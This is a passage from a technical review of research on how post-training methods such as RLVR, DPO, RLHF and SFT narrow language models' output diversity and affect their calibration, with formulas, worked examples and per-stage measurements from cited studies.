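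An average can also hide gains when losses offset them. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed only the problems that the base model had failed in all of 256 attempts, and found that some became solvable during training, including on a held-out benchmark. A few such cases would arise by chance. A problem with a true success rate of one in 500 goes unsolved in 60% of batches of 256 attempts, and then has a 40% chance of being solved in a new batch. But the paper analyses sampling noise separately, and it also found that restricting updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on easier problems could lower it. With GRPO, a problem that hard contributes to training only if a later group of samples contains a success.

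ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, is the best-known counterexample to Yue and colleagues. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) summarises its argument as being that long enough training can make some problems solvable that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. NVIDIA, whose researchers developed ProRL, reports that the gains eventually stalled and that sampling more outputs per prompt restarted them. This is consistent with larger groups of outputs being more likely to contain a success. At a success rate of 0.1%, only 3% of groups of 32 contain one, compared with 40% of groups of 512.

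Evidence from inside the networks is also mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features that had no detectable link to reasoning early in training but a clearly positive one by the end. The paper interprets this as a sign that training built new behaviour. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the final output distribution but not how the model internally represents arithmetic errors. The two results are compatible because the second covers only one kind of representation. New strategies may also be narrow. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), a model learned the intended strategy for its training task but fell back on a brittle alternative on unfamiliar tasks.

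Overall, the evidence suggests that training can take a model beyond the base model's ability, but short runs on problems of ordinary difficulty seem mostly to redistribute probability among answers the base model could already produce. According to the survey, apparent conflicts between findings often reflect differences in how well the base model already suits the task. The number of successful samples the model produces during training probably matters as much.

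### From checked answers to human preferences

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with a checker. The loop does not require one, since a policy trained on a reward model also learns only from its own samples. But several of the other findings depend on features that preference training lacks.

With a checker, GRPO's updates stop naturally once every sample is correct, because all the samples get the same score. A reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, and GRPO's normalisation magnifies even small differences. For example, scores of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70 produce the same advantages as one correct answer and three wrong ones. Training therefore keeps separating answers of nearly equal quality. This sharpens the policy if the small differences reflect familiarity, but it can favour any answer if they are noise.

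Learning from errors alone is also hard to apply to preference fine-tuning, because a preference score doesn't mark any answer as wrong. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem with graded rewards. If four attempts at a problem all fail, with scores of −2, −2, −2 and −1, GRPO reinforces the last one because it is the least bad. CoRPO instead compares each score with the group's average or a minimum score for correctness, whichever is higher, so that no failed attempt is reinforced. When models were trained to judge answers in mathematics or programming, those trained with CoRPO transferred better from either subject to the other. To use this method with preference scores, a developer would first have to decide what minimum score counts as good enough.

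The entropy results transfer least to RLHF. Cui and colleagues used no KL penalty, whereas RLHF normally keeps one, and the optimum with a penalty has entropy above zero. In theorem proving, a stronger penalty stopped the decline in pass@N at large N. Rank bias may well occur with reward models, but He and colleagues measured it only with exact rewards. Pass@512 also matters little to a user who reads one answer.

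### Repeated rounds of preference training

Preference training has a slower loop of its own. Developers often collect new comparisons between answers from the latest model, train on them, and repeat. Many also refresh the reference model, replacing it partly or wholly with the latest policy. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analysed this cycle mainly for IPO, a relative of DPO, and obtained the same kinds of behaviour for DPO. In one round of IPO, the target is

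$$\pi^*(i) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\,e^{w_i/\beta}, \qquad w_i = \sum_j \mu_j P_{ij}$$

$P_{ij}$ is the probability that raters prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$, and $\mu$ is the distribution the compared answers are sampled from. So $w_i$ is the average win rate of answer $i$ against answers sampled from $\mu$.

The refresh fraction $f$ and the on-policy share $s$ control the repetition. The reference stays fixed when $f = 0$, and the current policy $\pi_t$ replaces it completely when $f = 1$. For values in between, the new reference is proportional to $\pi_t^{\,f}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-f}$. The on-policy share $s$ is the fraction of compared answers that come from the current policy rather than a fixed source.

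If raters prefer A to B 60 to 40 and there are no other answers, the two win rates always differ by 0.1. Each round adds $0.1/\beta$ to the log-odds of A over B, and the refresh fraction $f$ determines how much of the previous gain carries over. With β = 0.1 and even starting odds, a fixed reference keeps the odds at 2.7 to 1 after any number of rounds. With $f = 0.5$ they settle at 7.4 to 1, and with $f = 0.9$ at about 22,000 to 1. With a full refresh they grow by a factor of 2.7 every round without limit. A partial refresh has the same effect on the final odds as multiplying β by $1-f$.

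This collapse does not favour an answer for having started out ahead. If raters were indifferent between A and B, full refreshes would leave the odds of A against B unchanged, and partial ones would return those odds to their value in the original reference. Chen and colleagues proved that when raters' preferences form a consistent, strict ranking, a full refresh drives all the probability to the top answer, whichever answer the starting model favoured. A typicality bias would change this, because raters would reward familiarity again in every round.

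On-policy comparisons increase concentration further when there are more than two answers. Suppose a third answer, C, loses to B 95% of the time and, under the Bradley–Terry model, to A 96.6% of the time. Because A and B have similar win rates against C, comparisons with C barely distinguish them. As the policy produces C less often, the gap between the overall win rates of A and B grows, from 0.058 when half the sampled rivals are C to 0.098 when only 2% are, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed. Chen and colleagues proved a general version of this for rankings in which a few good answers stand well above a long tail of poor ones.

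Preferences can also be cyclic, as when raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 60 to 40. No answer is then best, and the natural place for the policy to settle is an even split among the three. With β = 0.1 and fully on-policy comparisons, the policy is certain to settle there if the refresh fraction is below about 0.13. Above about 0.82, it moves away from the even split and keeps oscillating around it. Convergence is easier to guarantee with a larger β, a smaller refresh fraction or more comparisons from a fixed source.

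Chen and colleagues checked these predictions by simulation. They took sets of four answers from HelpSteer and turned the differences in human ratings into preference probabilities, which gave 4,924 consistent rankings and 118 cyclic ones. Over 3,000 rounds, more refreshing or a smaller β brought entropy close to zero for the consistent rankings and strengthened oscillation for the cyclic ones. They did not train a language model, and they started every run from an even split over the four answers, so the simulations could not test whether an initial favourite has an advantage. The cycles also arose partly because they picked the rating scale for each pair at random.

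The cycle may also affect the reward model. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026), Gauthier, Bach and Jordan analyse rounds in which developers retrain the reward model on the policy's latest outputs. They show that retraining can reinforce the reward model's mistakes instead of correcting them. The policy moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates, and those outputs then dominate the data for the next reward model, though they may have been rare in the original policy. In their small-scale tests, retraining was most likely to reinforce mistakes when the reward model was too simple to represent what people value. Penalising the policy for its influence on later reward models prevented the collapse, including in a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

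## How much variety is lost, and at which training stage

Toy examples can show how training might narrow a model, but not how much it does in practice. To measure this, researchers sample many outputs to the same prompt after each training stage and check how much they differ, though the result depends on what counts as a difference.

### Counting words and comparing meanings

The simplest measures count repeated wording. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) pools all the outputs to a prompt and counts the different sequences of $n$ tokens:

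$$\text{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left[1-(1-1/V)^T\right]}$$

$U$ is the number of different sequences, $T$ is the total number of sequences, and $V$ is the vocabulary size. The denominator is the number of different items that $T$ random draws from the vocabulary would give. Dividing by it corrects for the tendency of longer texts to contain more repetition.

The average distance between embeddings, the usual measure of variety in meaning, is 0 when all the outputs mean the same and close to 1 when they are unrelated. The Vendi score turns the same embeddings into an effective number of distinct outputs. It divides the table of pairwise similarities by the number of outputs, finds the eigenvalues λ of the resulting matrix, and computes

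$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

Sixteen outputs that form two equal groups, identical within each group and unrelated across them, score exactly 2.

Even these two measures can disagree. If 15 of 16 answers are identical and the last is unrelated, the average distance is 0.125 and the Vendi score is 1.26. If every pair of answers is 0.125 apart, the average distance is the same but the Vendi score is 1.97. This second set doesn't contain two kinds of answer, so the "effective number" isn't a literal count.

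Another measure uses natural language inference (NLI), in which a classifier estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The score is near 0 when the outputs imply one another and above 1 when contradictions outweigh agreement. Different wrong answers to the same arithmetic problem contradict each other, so errors raise the score.

Measures of variety in wording and meaning can move in opposite directions. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3 on creative writing, variety in wording rose while variety in meaning fell. Part of the rise in wording may be an artefact. EAD, the wording measure, pools all the stories, so a base model that repeats a phrase within one story scores low even if the stories have little in common. The base model's EAD was 0.23 at the temperature of 0.6 that Karouzos and colleagues used, and 0.36 at the model's recommended settings, which include a temperature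 of 1.

The way variety is measured can also affect which training stage seems responsible for its loss. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in next-token predictions from variety among complete outputs and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

The early result that later papers usually cite comes from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO against a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. For each of 500 test posts, they sampled 16 summaries from the SFT model and 16 from the RLHF model at temperature 1.

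The RLHF model's summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and embedding distance. NLI scores showed no meaningful difference. When Kirk and colleagues took one summary per post and measured variety across posts, the RLHF model was again less varied, but by a much smaller margin. This second drop suggests that RLHF made the model's style more uniform whatever the input.

The reward model's preferences may not fully explain that uniformity. In best-of-16 sampling, the SFT model writes 16 summaries of each post and the reward model picks one. The chosen summaries were at least about as varied across posts as ordinary SFT samples, in both wording and embedding distance. But picking from 16 samples can shift the output distribution only so far, and PPO may have shifted it further towards the same preferences.

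Two other results in the same study don't fit a simple account of RLHF. On instruction following, initial tests found no meaningful difference in variety between the SFT and RLHF models. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the measures, which were designed for short texts, work poorly on long answers. They also strengthened the KL penalty, which generally moves the target distribution towards the more varied SFT model. Quality fell, as expected, but so did the variety of summaries for each post, so the trained policies may not have reached their target distributions.

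The RLHF model beat the SFT model on both tasks, including on inputs unlike the training data. But the comparison used the SFT model as its baseline, so it doesn't measure how much variety was lost between pretraining and the end of SFT.

### Three training routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss of variety from the base model onwards. Olmo 3's developers released checkpoints along three training routes from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. The Think and Instruct routes both go through SFT, DPO and RLVR, but only Think models reason before answering. The RL-Zero route applies reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO.

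The study covered 13 checkpoints, including six RL-Zero models with different rewards or training lengths. It used 15 tasks, ranging from summaries and mathematics to stories and contested questions, most with 500 prompts. Each model produced 16 outputs per prompt, and for Think models the researchers compared only the final answers. The table gives changes in average embedding distance, in percentage points of the base model's value.

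| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct routes end with similar variety but lose it at different stages. Think had less variety left when DPO began, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because DPO removed about a tenth of what Think still had, compared with more than a third of what Instruct had.

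Karouzos and colleagues link the pattern to the training data. Think's 2.3 million SFT examples came from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's 2.2 million came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. A model trained to imitate two similar teachers will presumably produce about as little variety as they do.

Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model after that model's own SFT, which had already removed 62% of the base model's variety. The −38 figure for Instruct therefore means that its SFT stage added back 24 points. This shows that supervised training can restore variety as well as remove it, at least when a narrowed model trains on broader data.

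This shared history also limits what the study can show about causes. The two routes differ in their starting checkpoint, their teachers, the kind of answer they train on and their DPO data. No run changed only the number of teachers or applied different methods to the same data. The comparison shows that the same sequence of methods can lose variety at different stages, but not how much of the loss each method or dataset caused.

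The effects also varied by task. DPO cut the Instruct model's variety by 63 points on CRUXEval, which tests predicting code output, but raised it by 21 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Reinforcement learning then lowered variety on GSM8K by 37 points.

RL-Zero retained 93% of the variety partly because most of its models changed little. Their accuracy on GSM8K ended between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. The model from one longer run, which rewarded working code, did change a lot. It solved about two-thirds of the HumanEval programming problems on the first attempt. Its outputs were slightly more varied overall than the base model's (0.44 versus 0.41), but its correct outputs were less varied (0.07 versus 0.12). Reinforcement learning can therefore reduce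 variety among correct answers without reducing overall variety.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the collapse in variety, by making the Think models answer immediately. They report that this recovered no variety and conclude that the collapse lies in the weights. In their per-task figures, however, the final Think model's embedding distance roughly doubled on the three summarisation tasks. For Reddit posts it rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The AI judge rated these summaries much lower, so some of the extra variety probably came from bad ones. On the other 12 tasks, variety recovered little or not at all.

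### Lost errors and lost alternatives

On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the removal of errors from narrowing among correct answers. They measured the average distance among all 16 outputs, $D_{\text{all}}$, and among the correct ones, $D_{\text{correct}}$, using prompts with at least two correct answers. The share of the loss that is real narrowing is then

$$\frac{D_{\text{correct}}^{\text{before}}-D_{\text{correct}}^{\text{after}}}{D_{\text{all}}^{\text{before}}-D_{\text{all}}^{\text{after}}}$$

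They report 57–64% in mathematics and less than 10% on HumanEval, in addition to the 83% on IFEval and 38% on MBPP mentioned earlier. Nearly all of the loss on HumanEval therefore comes from removing wrong programs.

The averages in the same paper give somewhat different shares. For the final Think model on IFEval, the distance fell from 0.349 to 0.196 among all outputs and from 0.333 to 0.187 among correct ones, so the share is 0.146/0.153, or about 95%. The same calculation gives 65% on MBPP. Averaging differently over prompts or models might explain the difference. IFEval's share is near the top in both sets of figures, but narrowing explains most of the loss on MBPP only in the set calculated from these averages.

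Correct programs also seem to become much more alike in structure on MBPP. Karouzos and colleagues compared the programs' syntax trees, and the average distance between trees fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think and 0.69 for Instruct. On HumanEval, the average was 0.59 for both the base model and Instruct.

All these before-and-after comparisons share a weakness: they measure the base and trained models on different sets of problems. The base model usually gets two correct answers only on problems that are fairly easy for it, while a trained model also does so on harder ones. If harder problems allow fewer approaches, the average distance among correct answers will fall even if variety on each problem stays the same.

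Narrowing can make repeated sampling less useful, for instance when a user takes the most common of 16 answers. Two models were each right about 49% of the time on algebra problems, but this kind of voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and 7 for the Think model answering without reasoning. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. That may not fully explain the difference, because voting also works better when wrong answers differ from one another.

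### The same stages in OLMo 2

Measures of wording and meaning may miss a pattern that a reader would notice, such as ten stories with the same twist. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, therefore gave a base model one response after another and recorded how surprising each was given the earlier ones. Because the model can learn from context, later responses become easier to predict if they share a pattern it can pick up.

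Random noise would remain surprising, so Khoriaty and colleagues multiplied the surprise of the last response by a measure of coherence:

$$D = C \times a_n$$

$a_n$ is the number of bits of surprise per byte in the last of $n$ responses. The coherence term $C$ is $2^{-h}$, where $h$ is the average surprise per byte when the model reads each response without the others. The correction is imperfect, since in an artificial test the scoring model gave 0.29 to a set of scrambled responses and only 0.19 to a coherent set with three kinds of answer.

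They applied the measure to four stages of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, drawing ten responses per prompt and cutting the responses to equal length.

| | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General instructions (150 prompts) | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| Prompts chosen to allow varied answers (39) | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

SFT accounts for about three-quarters of the total drop on the general instructions and just under two-thirds on the other prompts. Some of this may be due to formatting, because the tuned models received each prompt in a chat template and the base model did not.

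SFT also removed more variety than DPO in Zhang and colleagues' measurements of Tülu 3's poems. But Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite an ablation by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO removed it. These results could be consistent if the loss at SFT depends on how varied the training examples are. Kirk and colleagues' SFT model learned from summaries of very many Reddit posts, and it still had plenty of variety for RLHF to remove. The Think model learned from two teachers and had much less variety left when DPO began.

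### Defaults that instructions can no longer change

A model that usually gives one view may still be able to give another when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) call this ability "steerability" and call a concentration on one view in ordinary use "default collapse". They tested whether training damages steerability too.

For each of six cultural values, Dierking and colleagues trained separate copies of a model towards each side, such as individualism or collectivism. Each question described an everyday decision with two reasonable options, one expressing each side of a value. They then tested the copies on new questions, including some on work and family, topics the training set left out. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

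The favoured side soon dominated the models' default answers. Under SFT, this happened within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. With further training, the models also became worse at taking the other side on request, until many chose the trained side whichever side the prompt asked for. Free-form answers changed more slowly. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, though this ability eventually declined too.

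Dierking and colleagues found that a weaker KL penalty made the loss of steerability worse in both RLHF and DPO. They multiply the penalty by 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty and more pressure from the reward, the reverse of the usual convention.

In most of the failures, the model seems to have lost the ability to tell which option matched the requested view. The researchers briefly trained the final Llama models, whose steerability was near zero, to identify the view each option expressed. Steerability on new questions rose above 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained defaults. However, some of the improvement may have come from the similar wording of the prompts used for this training and for steering.

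Verbalised sampling partly restored lost variety, but these results suggest that prompting cannot always do so. They also clearly show collapse without rich-get-richer dynamics. The trained option took over even when the original model had leaned towards the other, because the labels or rewards consistently favoured the trained one. The collapse did not depend on training on the model's own samples either, since in the RLHF runs the researchers computed the average reward exactly over the two options instead of sampling answers.

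### Models that vary more than people

A base model is only one possible standard for variety. Skobelev and colleagues, who compared models with people instead, used the collision probability, which is the chance that two responses to the same prompt coincide. For exact matches under a distribution $p$, it is

$$C(p)=\sum_i p_i^2$$

and its inverse is another effective number of answers. For programs, they replaced exact matches with the similarity of syntax trees.

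Most of the tuned models varied less than people did on surveys. On programming problems, the two Qwen models varied more than the people whose accepted solutions served as the target, while the two Gemma models varied less. More variety would therefore have made the Qwen models match the target less closely.

They tested ordinary SFT on human responses as a remedy. With more than about 3,000 survey answers, all four models came within 10% of the typical human collision rate on each of the three surveys. On programming, fine-tuning moved both the overly varied and the overly narrow models closer to the human level. But small datasets could move a model further from the human rate. The model that started closest to it on surveys first rose to 2.22 times the human rate on one survey, and recovered only with more data.

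A bound explains why enough data should help. If $p$ is the human distribution and $q$ is the model's, then

$$|C(p)-C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

SFT on samples from $p$ reduces the right-hand side. If the KL divergence is 0.01, for example, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. This guarantees variety only to the extent that the training data have it, so a model that closely copies two narrow teachers will also be narrow.

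Skobelev and colleagues also show that random error in fitting tends to reduce variety. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, so their collision probability is 0.5. A model fitted to one small dataset learns a 70–30 split, and a second model fitted to another learns a 30–70 split. The two models average to the correct split, but each has a collision probability of 0.58, so both look partly collapsed even though neither answer had an advantage at the start. In practice, a systematic error can offset this effect, so a small dataset can also leave a model too varied.

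### Tracking the odds between good answers

A drop in any of these measures could therefore come from narrow training data, fitting noise, one-sided rewards or the removal of errors, none of which requires an update rule that favours likely outputs. For example, the lighthouse stories that Hamilton and Mimno traced to post-training data could have become common through imitation alone.

To detect sharpening, researchers would have to follow the odds between equally good outputs through each stage. If training raises all probabilities to a power $k$, then for any two such outputs

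$$\log\left(\frac{p_A}{p_B}\right)_{\text{after}} = k\,\log\left(\frac{p_A}{p_B}\right)_{\text{before}}$$

If we plotted the log-odds for many pairs of correct answers after a training stage against their log-odds before it, we would get a line of slope $k$. A slope above 1 means sharpening, and a slope of 1 means training kept the original odds. A slope near zero means the original odds no longer matter, as we would expect if the model had copied preferences from its data that were unrelated to its original ones. The ranking of correct Lean proofs by He and colleagues is close to this test, but it covers only one reinforcement-learning stage and compares individual texts instead of kinds of proof.

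Sixteen samples per prompt are too few to estimate the odds of uncommon answers reliably. An answer with a probability of 5% is missing from 44% of such sets. Noise in the starting odds also flattens the line and can hide real sharpening. Researchers would need hundreds of samples per prompt and a rule for deciding which outputs count as the same answer. They would also need to sample at temperature 1, because lower temperatures distort the odds.

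Even a slope above 1 would not identify the cause. SFT data may make the base model's most likely answers even more common, since the teacher models learned from similar text. Checking for this requires comparing the odds after SFT with those in the data. After DPO or RLHF, typicality bias could produce the same slope by giving familiar answers higher rewards.

An experiment could separate these causes by reversing the starting odds. Researchers would prepare one copy of a model that produces A three times as often as B and another that produces B three times as often as A, then give both the same preference training with equal rewards for A and B. If the updates favour likely outputs, each copy should shift further towards the output it already produced more often. If both shift towards A, something in the training signal favours A. Chance in sampling can also decide the result of a single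 run, so researchers would need to repeat the training many times from each starting copy.

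## What happens to calibration and uncertainty

Sharpening raises the probability of answers that were already likely, so it should affect a model's confidence as well as the variety of its answers. If those likely answers gain probability without being right more often, the model becomes overconfident. But overconfidence can have other causes, and a model can be overconfident in one way but not another.

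### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and takes the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

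Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. The table works through an example with 100 answers.

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| All | 100 | 69 | 69% | | 0.12 |

A low ECE doesn't guarantee a useful confidence score. A model that gave 69% for all 100 answers would have an ECE of zero, but nobody could use its confidence to find the mistakes. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It would be 0.21 for the constant 69% and 0.20 for a model that reported the true accuracy of each bin, so it improves slightly when confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

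"Confidence" can mean at least three things. The answer probability is what the softmax assigns to an option, such as A to D in a multiple-choice test. Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is. Agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. If an answer is a single token, agreement at temperature 1 approaches the answer probability as the number of samples grows. If answers are whole sentences, measuring agreement requires deciding which ones count as the same. Stated confidence is a separate output, so a model can give an answer with a probability of 99% and then write that it is 60% sure.

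In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the recent evidence therefore comes from open models.

### How sharpening inflates confidence

Suppose a model chooses between two options, assigns 70% probability to its top option, and is right 70% of the time. Squaring both probabilities gives 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to 84% and 16%. The top option doesn't change, so accuracy stays at 70%, but the expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to 0.14. The effect is the same whether the squaring comes from raters who like familiar text or from the optimiser.

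Sampling at a temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and restores 70% exactly. In general, a temperature of $k$ undoes a power of $k$ if the answer is a single choice from one softmax and training applied the same power to every question.

The last condition matters because a single temperature can't correct questions that training sharpened by different amounts. Suppose that, on a set of two-answer questions, training left half alone and cubed and renormalized the probabilities on the other half, which raises 70% to 93%. A temperature of 3 corrects the second half but lowers 70% to 57% on the first, and any lower temperature leaves the second half overconfident. So if one temperature corrects a model on many different tasks, training changed the scale at least roughly uniformly.

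### The early evidence

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) documents the best-known case of post-training harming calibration. The pretrained model's answer probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training made them less well calibrated.

A year earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had reported the same problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Their RLHF model looked very miscalibrated, but using a temperature of 2.5 on every test largely fixed it. If RLHF had only raised probabilities to the power 2.5 and rescaled them to sum to 1, 70% confidence in one of two answers would have become 89%. They also noted an earlier finding that, on a test of gender bias, RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. They described their calibration test as a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning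 might distort calibration in ways that temperature can't fix.

If temperature scaling restores calibration, that doesn't prove training sharpened the model's original preferences. It would work just as well if training had replaced the model's most likely answers with new ones and given those too much probability.

### Is the damage still only a change of temperature?

Tuning usually worsens calibration on multiple-choice tests. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared seven base models with their official tuned versions on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in all seven. For Gemma-3-12B, it rose from 0.02 to 0.53, while accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% with no matching gain in accuracy.

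*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this miscalibration a single temperature can remove when fitted to questions with known answers. On MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, ECE fell from 0.108 to 0.015 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.167 to 0.023 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 0.238 to 0.052 for Gemma-3-27B.

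But their comparison with the base models also found a change that sharpening cannot produce. They read off a provisional answer at every layer. On questions where the base and tuned models agreed, the layers behaved almost identically, and the tuned model just ended up more confident. Where the models disagreed, they diverged abruptly at some intermediate layer. Sharpening raises probabilities to a power, which never changes which option comes first, so training must have done something else on those questions.

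The loss of calibration also seems to vary within a text. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small add-on that chooses a separate temperature for each token. On three benchmarks, it improved the calibration of RLHF models by 10% to 50% over earlier methods.

Temperature scaling works much less well on stated confidence. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on several text-rating tasks. On its worst task, ECE was 0.624. Fitting a temperature reduced it only to 0.351, while Platt scaling, which fits an offset as well as a scale, reduced it to 0.005. This is probably because temperature can lower a stated confidence towards 50% but never below it, and only about 15% of the ratings were right. The 15% is inferred from the results after temperature scaling.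 The Brier score was 0.251, almost exactly what a model gets by saying 50% every time, and if confidence was near 50%, an ECE of 0.351 implies accuracy of about 15%. The study did not test a base model, so the error may not come from preference training.

### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Some tasks require a model to answer randomly, with specified probabilities. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested this by asking GPT-4o to output A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It gave A in all 200 calls. When the percentages were swapped, it gave B, so the instruction changed which answer it gave but didn't make it mix the two. When asked for the distribution itself, GPT-4o returned 70% and 30%.

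Over five such tasks, the average error was 0.52 for single samples and 0.03 for descriptions. The error is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other.

Raising the temperature is not a practical fix. The gap between the top two logits exceeded 14 on some targets. A 70–30 split corresponds to a gap of 0.85, so restoring it would take a temperature of nearly 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, and at that setting the top option would still be sampled 99.9% of the time. If the target is an even split, no finite temperature would restore it. A temperature of 17 would also turn the rest of a longer answer into gibberish.

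The same failure affects simulated surveys. When GPT-4o played the same respondent answering the same question 50 times, it gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. Pooling answers from many simulated respondents gave an error of 0.46 against real survey results, while asking the model once for the whole distribution of answers gave an error of 0.22.

Post-training makes this worse, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) contributes as well as preference training. In OLMo-2, the average error was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. A tuned Mistral model whose developers describe only SFT had an error of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base. A Qwen model that instead had much more pretraining, mainly on code, did slightly better than its base. The base models weren't reliable samplers either, and all three families failed on the two hardest targets.

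*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) compares raising the temperature with fine-tuning as ways to match a requested distribution. For Qwen3-8B, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 reduced the distance from the target distribution from 0.322 to 0.252. Fine-tuning on the task reduced it to 0.120 at temperature 1.

### When every sample agrees

Agreement among samples depends on variety more directly than the other two kinds of confidence do. A common way to catch mistakes is to ask the model a question ten times and distrust the answer if the samples disagree, but this fails if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

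Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often this can happen on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Liu drew ten answers per question, cut each off at 40 tokens, and grouped those that shared enough pairs of adjacent letters. All ten answers fell into one group on 1.0% of 200 questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B, and on 28.5% for the tuned version. The rate was much lower for the tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B (5.5%) and Mistral-7B (1.0%).

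Qwen has no public SFT-only checkpoint, so Liu used two other model families to separate the training stages. After SFT, Zephyr was trained with DPO, and Tülu 3 with DPO and then RLVR.

| | Base | After SFT | Final model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr, questions with one group | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Zephyr, average groups per question | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tülu 3, questions with one group | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
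| Tülu 3, average groups per question | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

Liu concludes that DPO drives the collapse and SFT preserves variety, but the table supports this only weakly. Zephyr's rise from 1.5% to 4.0% comes from five questions, and by average number of groups, SFT removed as much variety as DPO did. In Tülu 3, variety went back up after SFT. As with Olmo 3, the stage at which a model loses variety seems to depend on the recipe.

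Liu also varied the temperature, drawing five samples on each of 50 questions. The share of questions on which all five gave the same answer fell from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 38% at 1.5. Liu takes the remaining 38% as a sign that sampling settings cannot undo the collapse. But the test rules out only mild sharpening, because strong sharpening alone would also leave many such questions at 1.5. For example, training might raise the probabilities in a 70–30 choice to the fifth power and rescale them to sum to one. At a temperature of 1.5, the favourite would still have 94%, and all five samples would match about 75% of the time. At a temperature of 5, which fully restores the original split, they would match 17% of the time.

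The rates also depend heavily on the method. Allowing 200 tokens instead of 40 lowered Qwen's rate from 32% to 8% on a subset of 50 questions, partly because longer texts can differ more in wording. Mistral-7B's rate was 1.0% when Liu grouped answers by their letters and 78% on a smaller set when an embedding model was used to compare their meaning. Only comparisons that use the same method, such as the one between Qwen's base and tuned versions, are useful evidence about training.

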